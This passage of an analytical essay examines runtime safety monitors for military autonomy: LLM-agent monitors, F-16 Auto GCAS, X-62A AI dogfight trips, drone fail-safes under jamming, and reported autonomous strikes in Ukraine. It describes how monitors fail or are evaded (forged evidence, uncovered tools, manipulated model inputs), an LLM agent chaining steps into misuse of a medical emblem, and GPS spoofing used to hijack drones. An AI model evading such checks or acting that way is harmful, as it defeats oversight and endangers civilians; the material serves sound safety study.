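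*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) presents better evidence, but for a monitor with a less dangerous job. The monitor checks language-model agents that help military staff, for example by arranging medical evacuations. In the paper's example, an agent obtains protected medical status for a flight, plans a route across the front line, and then amends the cargo notes to include ammunition. Each step looks acceptable alone, but crossing the line with ammunition on board would misuse the medical emblem. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) criticises Arkin's governor because it judges single actions or short plans and so can miss a violation that builds up over time.

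The monitor of Kekatos and colleagues combines checks on location, the order of events and the meaning of text. In simulation it stopped every attack, with no false activations observed, while monitors that used only one or two of these checks let a substantial share through. When it refused an action, the episode still ended in an acceptable result about four times in five. It can also return an "unsure" verdict, which Arkin's true-or-false formulas can't express. But its protection fails if an agent has tools it doesn't cover or if someone can forge the evidence. The agents it checks also do not fire weapons.

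Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose going further by writing rules of engagement as executable legal clauses, tied to a named person and checked at each act. So far they have illustrated this only with a fictional military exercise, and they leave lethal weapons to a later paper.

The US Air Force's new combat drones, which will fly alongside crewed fighters, take a different approach. According to the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* (2026), their developers are building in runtime monitors aligned with the ASTM standard, logs that lawyers can review, and controls that let a person intervene. The monitors keep the software within tested limits, while commanders remain responsible for judging who is a lawful target and how much civilian harm is acceptable.

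## Fighter aircraft that take control from the pilot or the AI

The best flight evidence for monitors like those planned for these drones comes from crewed fighters. US Air Force F-16s have carried the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, since 2014. When an aircraft is about to hit the ground, Auto GCAS takes control from the pilot and pulls the aircraft up, unlike Patriot, where a person could veto the computer.

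Pilots can fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground when they faint in a hard turn, lose sight of the horizon in cloud, or stare at a target and don't notice their altitude. A cockpit alarm cannot help a pilot who has fainted. Crashes of this kind account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*.

### From the terrain map to the pull-up

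The FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS details* explains the method for an open-source version meant for civil aircraft. The fighter version follows the same outline:

1. The computer takes the aircraft's position, speed, bank angle and weight, and predicts the path it would follow if it began to recover now. On the F-16, the recovery is a roll to wings level and then a pull of about 5 g.
2. For each point on that path, it looks up the highest ground nearby in a stored terrain map. The search circle is wide enough to allow for position error.
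3. It adds a buffer of a couple of hundred feet for errors in the navigation, the map and the prediction, and for the time the computer needs.
4. If any point on the path is lower than the ground plus the buffer, the aircraft needs to recover.
5. Before acting, the system checks itself. If a sensor has failed, or the aircraft is landing, it does nothing.
6. Otherwise it flies the recovery, and the pilot resumes control once the aircraft has cleared the terrain.

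Auto GCAS applies the same test that the drone's monitor applied at its boundary, which is whether the fallback could still save the aircraft. A pilot may dive straight at a mountain, and Auto GCAS will not react as long as a recovery begun at that moment would clear the mountain.

The height of the takeover therefore depends on the dive. Of the 5 g pull, gravity leaves roughly 4 g to bend the flight path upwards, so an aircraft at speed *v* follows a curve of radius *r* = *v*²/(4*g*). From a dive angle *γ* it loses a height of *r*(1 − cos *γ*) before it levels out. At 200 metres per second, or about 390 knots, *r* is about 1,020 m. If delay and rolling take one second and the buffer is 60 m, the heights are:

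| Dive angle | Lost in the pull-up | Lost in the first second | Buffer | Height at takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 15 m | 35 m | 60 m | 110 m (360 ft) |
| 30° | 137 m | 100 m | 60 m | 297 m (970 ft) |
| 60° | 510 m | 173 m | 60 m | 743 m (2,440 ft) |

An alarm set to a fixed height would either sound far too late in the steep dive or sound throughout any low-level flight. The calculation also explains why the last moment to pull up can come surprisingly high above the ground. Popular Science reported that in 2020 Auto GCAS rescued two pilots who had fainted over the Nevada test range, taking control at about 2,600 feet in one case and 4,000 feet in the other. Both pilots woke during the pull-up and helped complete it.

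### Why Auto GCAS waits

According to the FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, the designers required the system, in order of priority, to do no harm, not interfere with the pilot, and avoid the ground.

"Do no harm" determines whether the system may act. If it can't verify which way up the aircraft is, it doesn't take control, because a recovery based on a false horizon could fly a healthy aircraft into the ground. "Do not interfere" delays the takeover as long as possible, and "avoid the ground" sets the latest time at which a recovery still works. The system therefore takes over when the predicted recovery path just touches the buffer. Civil aircraft that climb poorly have three possible recoveries: a straight climb, a left turn and a right turn. The open-source system waits until the last of these is about to become impossible.

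Auto GCAS waits until the last moment to take over because fighter pilots sometimes have to point the aircraft at the ground, as they do when strafing. Its first save, in 2014, came during a high-angle strafing attack, when it took over "at the very last possible second", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. If it took over three seconds earlier in the 30° dive above, it would do so 300 m higher and would interrupt many attacks that pilots had under control, so pilots would be tempted to switch it off.

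Pilots choose the terrain clearance before the flight and can override the recovery. Returning control immediately after the recovery makes sense for a trained pilot who has woken up or looked up from a target, but it would make less sense for faulty software, which might repeat the same dive.

### Saves, misses and false activations

Flight tests of the system that went into service began in 2009 on a two-seat F-16 at Edwards Air Force Base in California, after many years of research by the Air Force, NASA and Lockheed Martin. The predicted recovery path needs the most careful checking because every later step relies on it. The FAA VAIL Project recommends flying or simulating many recoveries, fitting the prediction model to some of them and testing it on the rest.

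The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* puts the count for the F-16 at 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Neither page is dated, so the current total may be higher.

A save means that the aircraft would have crashed without the system. This is easy to judge when the pilot was unconscious, but harder when the pilot might have pulled up half a second later. The F-22 has a different version of the system, which the Air Force Safety Center credits with three saves between 2016 and 2021. Lockheed Martin accepts only one of them as definite, according to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet*.

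Crash records avoid this problem. The FAA VAIL Project notes that in more than eight years no F-16 with Auto GCAS had a crash of the kind the system guards against. But that category covers only crashes of working aircraft, so it leaves out cases in which one fault disables both the pilot's instruments and the monitor.

Such a fault destroyed an F-16 on 6 May 2023. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*, the aircraft took off from Osan Air Base, South Korea, into thick cloud and lost part of its electrical power about 11 seconds later. The navigation unit stopped supplying valid data, and Auto GCAS failed with it. The pilot's main horizon display still moved in response to the stick, but its readings were wrong and it gave no warning. The standby display showed a different reading. The pilot could not tell which way was up and ejected 710 feet above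 the ground, less than three minutes after take-off, surviving with minor injuries.

Auto GCAS correctly abstained, because it needs reliable attitude data to roll the wings level. But the fault that disoriented the pilot also disabled the pilot's protection against disorientation. A second source of attitude data, with its own power supply, would have made the monitor more independent.

The aircraft's computers also held information that the pilot needed. They recorded the Auto GCAS failure, and later that the navigation or air data were bad, but the horizon display showed no fault. As with the *Gettysburg*'s broken IFF, an early, clear message about whether the equipment was working might have helped more than another reading from it. Nine days before the crash, the same aircraft had reported an Auto GCAS fault, and mechanics had replaced the navigation unit's batteries. The investigators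 found no evidence that this earlier fault contributed to the crash, and never established why the power failed.

False activations are harder to assess, because no public count seems to exist. Air & Space Forces Magazine mentions that the squadron that tested Auto GCAS kept testing fixes for problems found in the field, but it doesn't list the problems. If 600 F-16s each flew 200 hours a year and had two real emergencies between them, one needless pull-up in every 10,000 hours would mean 12 false activations a year for two real ones, which pilots might accept. One in every 100 hours would mean 1,200, and squadrons would probably turn the system off. Auto GCAS has stayed in service, which suggests that its actual rate is much closer to one in 10,000.

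### Machine-learned pilots on the X-62A

The X-62A, or VISTA, is a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test experimental flight software. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began its Air Combat Evolution programme in 2019 to develop AI that pilots could trust in a dogfight. The following year, an AI agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator. According to Defense News, those early agents had not learned to respect safety rules, including those that stop a pilot from breaking the aircraft.

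Real flights began in December 2022 with software from four developers. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports no major problems but some differences from the simulations. In September 2023 the X-62A flew mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, starting with defensive manoeuvres and building up to nose-to-nose passes. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the programme made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software.

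The two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were 1.1 seconds from meeting. A safety pilot who noticed a mistake at that distance would have had little time to correct it.

Much of the protection came from a system that predates the AI by more than 20 years. The Air Current describes "safety trips" that monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disconnects the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said that things still look bad for a moment after a trip and then slowly improve.

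The team did not change the trips while it rewrote the rest, which Gray considered hugely important. As in any Simplex design, this let engineers change the main controller freely, and they sometimes loaded new AI software within a day. Gray said that every test carried no more risk than an ordinary F-16 flight.

The developers also wrote safety rules into the agents themselves, covering both the training rules for mock combat and the limits of the airframe. These rules can steer an agent away from trouble before a trip interrupts the test. But any new version of the agent can break them, so they cannot replace limits enforced from outside the agent.

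### How often the limits tripped

The Air Force has not published the full list of limits or the number of trips. It said pilots never activated the safety switch during the dogfights, but that doesn't rule out trips, which happen without anyone pressing a switch. Defense News reported that the two pilots aboard never had to take over. Taken literally, that would rule out trips in the dogfights, because a trip gives control of the aircraft to the pilot. It is weaker evidence about the earlier flights, when engineers were still learning how the agents behaved outside a simulator.

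Even 21 flights without an intervention would be weak evidence about the agents. By the 3/*n* rule used earlier for nuclear switches, they would show only that the intervention rate is below about one in seven flights. The flights are better evidence that a team with a mature monitor and two pilots on board can test unproven software safely. Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* adds that officials withheld the score against the human pilot, and that there was then no way to certify an aircraft flown by machine-learned software.

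### A pilot with orders to break the limits

A safety trip ends the experiment. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor on the X-62A that instead takes control gradually and lets the aircraft keep flying at the edge of its limits. In five flights in September 2024, a human pilot tried to push the aircraft past those limits.

Many times a second, the monitor predicts what would happen if the aircraft began its fallback manoeuvre, a level turn through 180 degrees. Let *h* be the smallest safety margin along that predicted path. The monitor then mixes two commands:

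command = (1 − *λ*) × pilot's command + *λ* × fallback's command, with *λ* = e^(−*βh*)

The constant *β* sets how abruptly the monitor intervenes. With a value of 0.01 per foot, chosen here for illustration, the fallback has under 1% of the control when the margin is 500 feet, 37% at 100 feet and all of it at zero. A pilot who keeps flying towards the floor gradually loses the control needed to reach it, and regains that control by turning away.

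| Limit | What the pilot did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Between 0.2 and 4 g | Pulled hard on the stick | Exceeded the limit by a fraction of a g |
| Between 18,700 and 22,700 ft | Pushed at the ceiling, then the floor | Stayed inside, but bobbed up and down |
| A vertical boundary | Flew at it, then rolled towards it for about 25 seconds | Turned parallel and stayed out |
| Boundary, floor and g limits together | Attacked them repeatedly for ten minutes | Held the boundary and floor, with slight g overshoots |

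Singletary and colleagues report success on all 14 test points, but under the ASTM standard, exceeding a bound by any amount counts as a failure. The monitor capped the commanded g at exactly the limit, and the real aircraft exceeded the limit because it slightly overshot its commands. A lower cap would have left room for the overshoot.

The bobbing occurred near the floor, where the pilot's push and the monitor's correction alternated. A firmer takeover would have smoothed the flight, but the team wanted the pilot to keep some control. This trade-off is harder to remove. The monitor also began to intervene quite far from the floor, so it restricted some flying that was still safe.

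In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly, which the monitor did not limit. An aircraft can therefore stay within every limit its monitor enforces and still enter a dangerous state that those limits do not cover. Engineers use hazard analysis to look for such gaps. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022) applies it to a neural-network flight controller with a runtime monitor, and lists unsafe commands, the scenarios that could lead to each, and the resulting safety requirements.

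A pilot determined to break the rules is a good test of a monitor, perhaps a better one than an AI agent, though an agent may fail in ways that a test pilot would not think of trying. The same research group had earlier run a neural network under a similar monitor in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), but only in simulation, and the network's task was to fly straight and level. There is still no comparable public record of what the monitor did when an AI agent flew in a dogfight.

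### The tests of 2026

In April 2026 the Test Pilot School ran two programmes on the X-62A. One, HAVE HEAT, tested interception. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a live T-38 jet in eight flights. The AI used an infrared sensor on the X-62A. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test* reports that the AI also locked onto the target itself, which people had done in the earlier dogfights.

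The other programme, HAVE HOLIDAYS, tested "enhanced safety rules" to keep autonomous vehicles within limits set by their users, and put an outside company's agent on the aircraft, Kohler writes in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. Kohler doesn't say what the limits were, whether the agent ever reached them or how the rules responded.

User-set limits are more useful in combat than fixed ones, because the permitted area and altitude change with each mission. They are also easier to get wrong, because engineers can test a fixed g limit for years, while someone may mistype a new boundary an hour before take-off. Someone has to check the entry, and the monitor should reject values that make no sense, such as a floor below the local terrain.

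In a third project, HAVE REMY, students at the school flew more than 100 test points with an agent trained to evade missiles. According to The Aviationist, they also gave feedback on a different kind of monitor, software that compares an agent's behaviour in the air with its behaviour in simulation. The comparison might reveal that an agent is in a situation it wasn't trained for well before the aircraft nears any physical limit. But a mismatch isn't necessarily dangerous, and the software would miss a bad habit that the agent repeats exactly from simulation. Without published error rates, it is impossible to know how useful the warning is.

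### Several vendors' software on one drone

The Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, drones meant to accompany crewed fighters, have nobody on board to take over when a safety monitor trips. The fallback controller therefore has to bring the aircraft to safety itself or pass control to a remote operator.

The Air Force also wants to be able to change the software without changing the drone. In February 2026 it validated a shared architecture on several of these aircraft. The architecture is a government-owned set of interfaces that lets different companies' software fly the same drone. That month one of the drones, the YFQ-42A, flew for four hours with Collins Aerospace software while an operator on the ground gave it high-level commands.

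A flight in April went further, though it used Northrop Grumman's Talon IQ testbed rather than one of the drones. The Lieber Institute recounts that control passed between software from Applied Intuition, Accelint and Northrop Grumman during three hours in the air. General Atomics' *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone With Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight* describes a similar switch in 2025 between two companies' software on an MQ-20 drone.

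Each switch is risky because the incoming software takes over at whatever speed, bank angle and position the aircraft has at that moment, and its recovery manoeuvre may not work from there. A monitor that keeps running throughout the switch can hold both programs to the same set of safe states. If each company supplies its own monitor inside its own software, the protection changes during the switch, when constant protection matters most.

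Keeping the monitor independent of the companies' software also reduces the work of verification. Three companies' programs on three types of drone make nine combinations to verify, and each software update means verifying some of them again. With one independent monitor for each type of drone, there are only three monitors to verify, and they don't need verifying again when a company updates its software. An independent monitor also doesn't need access to a company's secret algorithms, whose secrecy the Lieber Institute identifies as an obstacle to government scrutiny. A company that built its own monitor would have a reason to set generous limits, because its product looks better when it is seldom interrupted.

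It isn't public who writes the monitors for these drones, which limits they enforce or whether one intervened during the April switches. The Lieber Institute describes developers building in their own monitors, which suggests that at least some come from the vendors. The government may have another layer beneath them, as there is on the X-62A, but it has not described one.

A YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off on 6 April that same month and was a total loss, which showed that independence from the autonomy vendor would not be enough. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to an autopilot that miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The company's president told Aviation Week that the autopilot at fault was a new, high-performance design.

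The autopilot sits below the mission-planning software, and a fallback controller may need it to carry out a recovery. The monitor also needs an accurate weight figure. If an aircraft is 20% heavier than the figure in its computer, the lift that should produce a 5 g pull produces about 4.2 g, and the pull-up from the 30° dive in the earlier table loses 172 m of altitude instead of 137 m. A monitor that takes its weight figure from the autopilot will have the same error. Public accounts of the crash do not establish whether any monitor could have helped.

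Flights resumed on 21 May with corrected software. Air Force Colonel Timothy Helfrich told Breaking Defense that the response to the crash supported the service's choice to accept risk in testing instead of in operations. That choice is reasonable for a drone flying over a desert with nobody aboard, and it should reveal faults that a cautious programme would miss. However, the public learns less from the testing when the monitors' records are not released.

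### Limits that instruments can measure

All the limits in these tests are set on quantities that instruments can measure: distance to the ground, height above a floor, distance to a boundary and load on the wings. Each one shrinks or grows as danger approaches, which gives the monitor time to act, and pulling up or turning away restores the margin.

Some rules about weapons fit the same pattern. A monitor can block a weapon release outside an approved zone because the zone has defined boundaries. It cannot check in the same way whether an object inside the zone is a lawful target, because no instrument measures how close an aircraft is to being civilian. There is also no recovery manoeuvre once a missile has hit. Arkin's governor had to assume that targets were correctly recognised, while the flight monitors on the F-16 and the X-62A don't need that assumption because they don't assess targets.

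In April 2026, the AI locked onto a friendly jet with people in it. A collision monitor would have kept the two aircraft apart, and a boundary monitor would have kept the X-62A over the range. Neither would have stopped the X-62A from firing a live missile if it had been carrying one.

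## Drones that lose their signal: safe states under jamming and spoofing

In the F-16 and X-62A tests, nobody was falsifying the instrument readings that the monitors relied on. A small battlefield drone receives its orders by radio and usually gets its position from navigation satellites such as GPS. An enemy can jam these signals by drowning them in noise, or spoof them by sending false ones. A drone can normally detect the loss of a jammed signal and start a fail-safe response, but if the signal is spoofed, it may fly on as if nothing were wrong.

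### Hover, land, return, continue or fall

Armies seldom publish how their drones respond to a lost signal, but the developers of open-source flight software do. PX4's *Safety Configuration (Failsafes)* lists the responses a drone's owner can choose for when the link to the ground station fails: do nothing, hold position, return, land, switch off the motors or terminate the flight. Betaflight, which runs on small drones, lets the owner choose whether the drone will drop, descend at a fixed throttle setting or fly home by GPS.

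| Response | What it still depends on | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hover | A position signal, or sensors that detect drift | The wind carries the drone away, or the battery runs low |
| Land | A height estimate and suitable ground | It comes down on a road or among enemy troops |
| Return | A position estimate, the stored home point and enough battery | It flies to the wrong place |
| Continue the mission | A position estimate and, for an attack, target recognition | It attacks when nobody can call it off |
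| Drop or self-destruct | A correct decision that the flight must end | Debris or explosive lands on whoever is below |

Returning home is the natural choice when a drone has lost only its control link, but a jammer may also block the satellite navigation it relies on to get there. Under ArduPilot's *Radio Failsafe*, a multi-rotor drone that loses its link and cannot use its GPS position lands instead. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* has a general rule that when several fail-safes trigger together, the drone takes the more severe action, so it lands if one fault calls for a return and another for a landing. Landing is sensible over a field at home, but over a front line it may let the enemy capture the weapon intact.

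A fixed-wing aircraft can't hover, so ArduPilot's *Plane Failsafe Function* describes a two-stage response to a lost link. The aircraft can first circle in case the link comes back, and then it takes a longer-term action such as flying home. If it has no GPS for more than 20 seconds, it switches to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed, heading and elapsed time. The error grows steadily. If the aircraft's wind estimate is off by 2 metres per second, its position estimate will be off by 1.2 km after ten minutes, and so will any boundary check that uses it.

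Under the default setting in ArduPilot's *Advanced Failsafe Configuration*, an aircraft terminates its flight immediately if its barometer has been unhealthy for five seconds. The owner can choose to rely on GPS height instead, with a safety margin of about 200 metres. The default protects other aircraft from a drone that can't measure its altitude, but a faulty barometer can destroy a drone that was flying normally.

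After the link to the ground returns, a drone that follows ArduPilot's *GCS Failsafe* stays in its fail-safe mode until the pilot changes it. Betaflight's *GPS Rescue 4.5* requires the pilot to move the sticks by more than 30% before it returns control. Both fail-safes are latched, meaning that the signal's return alone does not end them. ArduPilot's dead reckoning, by contrast, ends when the GPS signal returns, so a separate check has to catch a false signal.

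### Fail-safes that an attacker can exploit

In *Tractor Beam*, Noh, Kwon and colleagues (2019) tested whether an attacker could use this kind of recovery to hijack a drone. They wanted a defensive way to make a drone carrying explosives leave an airport, because jamming it would make it hover or land there. Hovering or landing is a safe state for the drone but endangers the airport.

They studied four consumer drones and, with government approval for the radio tests, combined field experiments with simulation. The result for the 3DR Solo comes from simulation. By spoofing GPS, they could send every one of the four in a direction of their choice:

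| Drone | What it does when GPS returns after a failure | Error in direction | Sideways miss after 1 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Phantom 3 Standard | Hovers, using GPS again | Under 20° | Under 342 m |
| DJI Phantom 4 | Hovers, using GPS again | Under 3° | Under 53 m |
| Parrot Bebop 2 | Resumes its planned flight | Under 10° | Under 174 m |
| 3DR Solo | Stays in the fail-safe | Under 9° | Under 157 m |

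The DJI and Parrot drones started relying on GPS again as soon as they received a signal, even a false one. Their designers had considered tall buildings briefly blocking the satellites, but not someone sending a false signal after the real one was lost.

The Solo had a better recovery rule, because it did not leave the fail-safe automatically, but it had a different weakness. It compared GPS with its own motion sensors and tolerated several mismatches before entering the fail-safe, because reflections from buildings cause brief errors in ordinary flight. An attacker could exploit this tolerance. A stricter check would have removed the weakness but interrupted many innocent flights through cities. Noh and colleagues expected that anyone who needed a drone to finish its mission would choose the more tolerant check.

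These are old consumer models, so the figures don't apply to current drones, especially military ones. Military receivers can use an encrypted GPS signal that is much harder to fake, although encryption doesn't stop jamming. Newer drones also have more navigation aids, such as cameras. *An Experimental Study of GPS Spoofing and Takeover Attacks on UAVs*, by Sathaye, Strohmeier and colleagues, examines drones with these aids and lists the obstacles to taking complete control of one through GPS alone without crashing it.

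Noh and colleagues thought the best protection for legitimate drones was a traffic-control network that would compare each drone's path with its planned route and intervene if it deviated. That may suit parcel deliveries, but in a war an enemy would also target the network's own radio link.

### Attacks that continue without a link

In Ukraine, an attack drone that aborts over enemy territory when jamming cuts its radio link is usually lost. One alternative is a fibre-optic drone, which is controlled through a thin glass fibre that unwinds behind it and that radio jamming cannot affect (*Speed and Risk*, 2026). These drones now make up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables* (Vivdych, 2026). The fibre keeps the operator in control until impact, so a person can still call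 off the attack. But the fibre can snap, so designers must still choose what the drone does when it loses its link.

The other response to jamming is to let software fly the final approach. Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, describes drones that a pilot flies by hand until a neural network recognises the target and takes over the steering. 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026) reports that Ukraine increasingly uses drones that can finish their task after jamming has cut off the operator. Full autonomy remains rare, according to The Cipher Brief, and in most systems a person makes or supervises the decision.

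If a drone loses its link after the operator has chosen the target, it still has authorisation to strike and a camera view of the target, but the operator can no longer call off the attack. A drone that loses contact 500 metres from the target at 20 metres per second flies on for 25 seconds, long enough for a bus to pull up beside a parked truck. Somebody has to decide beforehand whether the drone should still hit the truck, and public accounts of these drones seldom mention a rule for this.

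Navigation without satellites extends this period from seconds to hours. Murdoch (2026) reports in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* that Russia has fitted its long-range Geran drones with a system that compares the ground below with stored map images. Such a drone can reach its target area without GPS, but reaching the area does not determine what it should attack.

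On 6 July 2026, Russian drones struck a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Ukrainian experts believe the drone responsible chose its final target itself, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of an investigation by *The New York Times*. The drones had cameras and small Nvidia computers but no antennas for operator control, and the group of about six transmitted no signals. An operator apparently programs the drone to fly to a place such as a petrol station, where its software picks out an object it has been trained to recognise, such as a propane tank. Ruberry (2026) writes in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that these may be the first people Russia has killed without a human making the final decision.

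The evidence comes from Ukrainian officials and investigators, and the newspaper's reporters photographed wreckage from other drones of the same kind. Still, the missing antenna is hard to explain if a person was making the final decision. Without it, the drone also could not have received an abort order. The experts found stored terrain images and code that showed which kinds of object the drone would attack, so it had a loose envelope made up of a route and a list of targets. The reports describe no rule for calling off the attack when people are nearby. A location check would not have helped the three people who died, because the petrol station was the drone's intended destination.

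Ukraine's former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov has said that the country has also been testing independent target selection in Russian-occupied Crimea. A drone developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, has claimed that around mid-2024 ten Ukrainian drones cut their own links near Chasiv Yar, searched for Russian soldiers and killed some of them. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed this. Officially, Ukraine fields no system that selects and attacks targets without human involvement, and it prohibits AI in the final stage of an interception. That prohibition is hard to reconcile with the reports that software steers the last stretch of flight, unless it applies only to the choice of target.

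### Withdraw at once, restore slowly

Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher in Washington, has proposed rules for what a weapon may do as it loses and regains its signals. In a June 2026 essay for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, Oktenli argues that the check on a weapon's actions should sit outside the AI model, preferably anchored in hardware that the model can't control. This is the same idea as Anderson's tamper-proof reference monitor, but there is a newer reason for it. An enemy who can shape a model's inputs may be able to make it treat a forbidden action as allowed, and the same manipulation wouldn't work on a separate check.

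The essay's second rule is to fail towards inaction. Before a high-stakes action, the system waits a limited time for authorisation and aborts if none arrives. The level of authorisation required depends on the stakes. Moving or collecting more sensor data may need none, while a strike near protected civilian buildings needs a person's explicit approval. If jamming blocks that person's reply, the system aborts the strike.

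Oktenli's August essay for the Modern War Institute describes the risks of restoring a weapon's permission to attack too quickly when its signal improves. Suppose a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target, loses its link and its GPS and correctly gives up permission to attack. If the software restores permission after a single clean position reading, the weapon may repeatedly gain and lose permission as the signal hovers around the threshold, which Oktenli calls "permission flapping". An enemy who can switch a jammer on and off could also influence when the weapon is allowed to fire.

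The remedy is to withdraw permission immediately and restore it only after stronger evidence. Take a weapon that needs a signal quality of at least 0.7, and compare a symmetric rule with one that requires three good readings in a row before it restores permission:

| Reading | Signal quality | Symmetric rule | Three good readings needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | Permitted | Permitted |
| 2 | 0.4 | Withdrawn | Withdrawn |
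| 3 | 0.8 | Restored | Still withdrawn |
| 4 | 0.4 | Withdrawn | Still withdrawn |
| 5 | 0.8 | Restored | Still withdrawn |
| 6 | 0.4 | Withdrawn | Still withdrawn |
| 7 | 0.8 | Restored | Still withdrawn |
| 8 | 0.8 | Permitted | Still withdrawn |
| 9 | 0.8 | Permitted | Restored |

The symmetric rule restores permission three times, twice just before the signal fails again. The slower rule restores it once, at reading 9, but that is two readings after the signal has really recovered.

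The slower rule has a larger drawback in ordinary noise, because it gives the weapon permission only when the last three readings were all good. If each reading has a 90% chance of being good, independently of the others, the symmetric rule gives permission 90% of the time and the slower rule 0.9³, or 73%. A rule requiring ten good readings would give permission 35% of the time.

The benefit of requiring several good readings in a row also depends on their errors being independent. If a bad signal passes for good on one reading in five, three independent readings in a row will all pass only once in 125. But a spoofer who can fake one good reading can probably fake three, since they all come through the same receiver. Waiting longer protects against noise and clumsy jamming, but the weapon needs evidence from a different source to protect against a competent spoofer. Oktenli lists independent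 corroboration and fresh operator input as alternatives to persistence. He lets the choice depend on the mission and asks only that designers declare the rule and that testers attack it.

It also recommends tying each permission to the evidence behind it, so that the permission lapses if the target track, navigation solution or model version changes before the weapon fires. Otherwise, a drone could get approval to fire on one truck, lose sight of it behind a building and use the same approval on the next truck to appear.

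Oktenli's *Authority-Governed Assured Autonomy Rover Testbed* describes a design for a small test vehicle in which a score for trust in the sensors controls how much the rover may do. The rover loses freedom when the score falls below 0.6 and regains it only above 0.8, after a minimum wait. The 0.8 readings in the table would never restore permission under this rule, because they don't exceed the threshold. The design also allows no more than two changes of level in any ten seconds. This limit should count only restorations, because if it also counted withdrawals, it could block the withdrawal that follows a second failure.

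The rover's lowest level switches off all its motors. This is a reasonable safe state for a wheeled vehicle, but a multi-rotor drone that did the same would fall.

### 250 simulated flights

In *Authority-Governed UAV Autonomy for Contested Environments*, Oktenli (2026) tested a version for drones in 250 runs of a browser-based simulation. The five scenarios included GPS spoofing, loss of the radio link, conflicting sensor readings, and several failures at once. The system detected a collapse in sensor trust in under 200 milliseconds, changed the drone's permission level in about 150 milliseconds, and started its recovery procedure when conditions became severe.

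If the two delays simply add, a drone flying at 20 metres per second would cover 7 metres before its permissions changed. But these times come from the simulation's own clock, with no flight computer, radio or real sensor involved, and real delays include rare long ones, which matter most for a monitor. A simulated attack also includes only what its author thought of. By the 3/*n* rule, even 250 runs without a failure would show only that failures occur in less than 1.2% of cases like the simulated ones, and a jamming crew will look for cases unlike them.

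*Quantifying the Sim-to-Real Governance Gap*, a research proposal by Oktenli addressed to DARPA, reports a separate set of 350 runs in which 3.4% of actions were unsafe under the graded system, compared with 18.7% under Simplex switching and 42.3% under a single threshold. For its planned physical tests, the proposal defines an unsafe action as a command that exceeds the speed or turn rate allowed at the current level of permission. If the simulations used the same definition, the comparison favours the graded system, which exists to enforce those limits. A better measure would be how often each design led to a collision, a boundary crossing or a wrong attack.

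Oktenli plans a modest 75 runs of the rover, 15 for each of five faults, which range from a covered sensor to a combined attack. Oktenli would count the simulation as a fair guide if the rover's rate of unsafe actions were at most three times the simulated rate. The proposal describes the rover as operational, but the testbed's own page lists assembly, software and physical testing as unfinished. *HMAA — Hierarchical Mission Authority Architecture* (2026), Oktenli's technical report on the underlying software, also leaves hardware tests to future work. For now, the case for slow recovery rests on the argument and on the behaviour of the drones in the *Tractor Beam* study. These support the principle fairly well but provide very little support for any particular threshold.

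### Jamming to create a sanctuary

If jamming takes away a weapon's permission to attack, an enemy who knows this can jam all the time to protect itself. Oktenli raises this objection and replies that leaving the permissions unchanged wouldn't defeat the jamming. The weapon would still have poor evidence about its position and target, but would attack anyway.

Oktenli's alternative is a reduced set of permitted actions, agreed before the mission, in which the weapon loses only the permissions whose evidence has failed. For an armed drone with a camera, it might look like this:

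| What has failed | Permission withdrawn | What the drone may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Control link | Attack anything the operator has not already approved | Navigate, observe, return, perhaps finish an approved attack |
| Satellite navigation | Attack wherever the zone boundary matters, unless terrain images confirm the position | Follow a target, relay data, fly home by other means |
| Camera | Attack any target it must recognise by sight | Navigate, relay data, return |
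| All three | Attack anything | Hold, land or end the flight |

Jamming offers less protection when losing one signal doesn't disable all of a drone's functions. A drone that can't attack may still follow a convoy out of the jammed area or report where it went. An army can also send a different kind of drone, such as one controlled through a fibre-optic cable. A jammer that transmits continuously also reveals its position.

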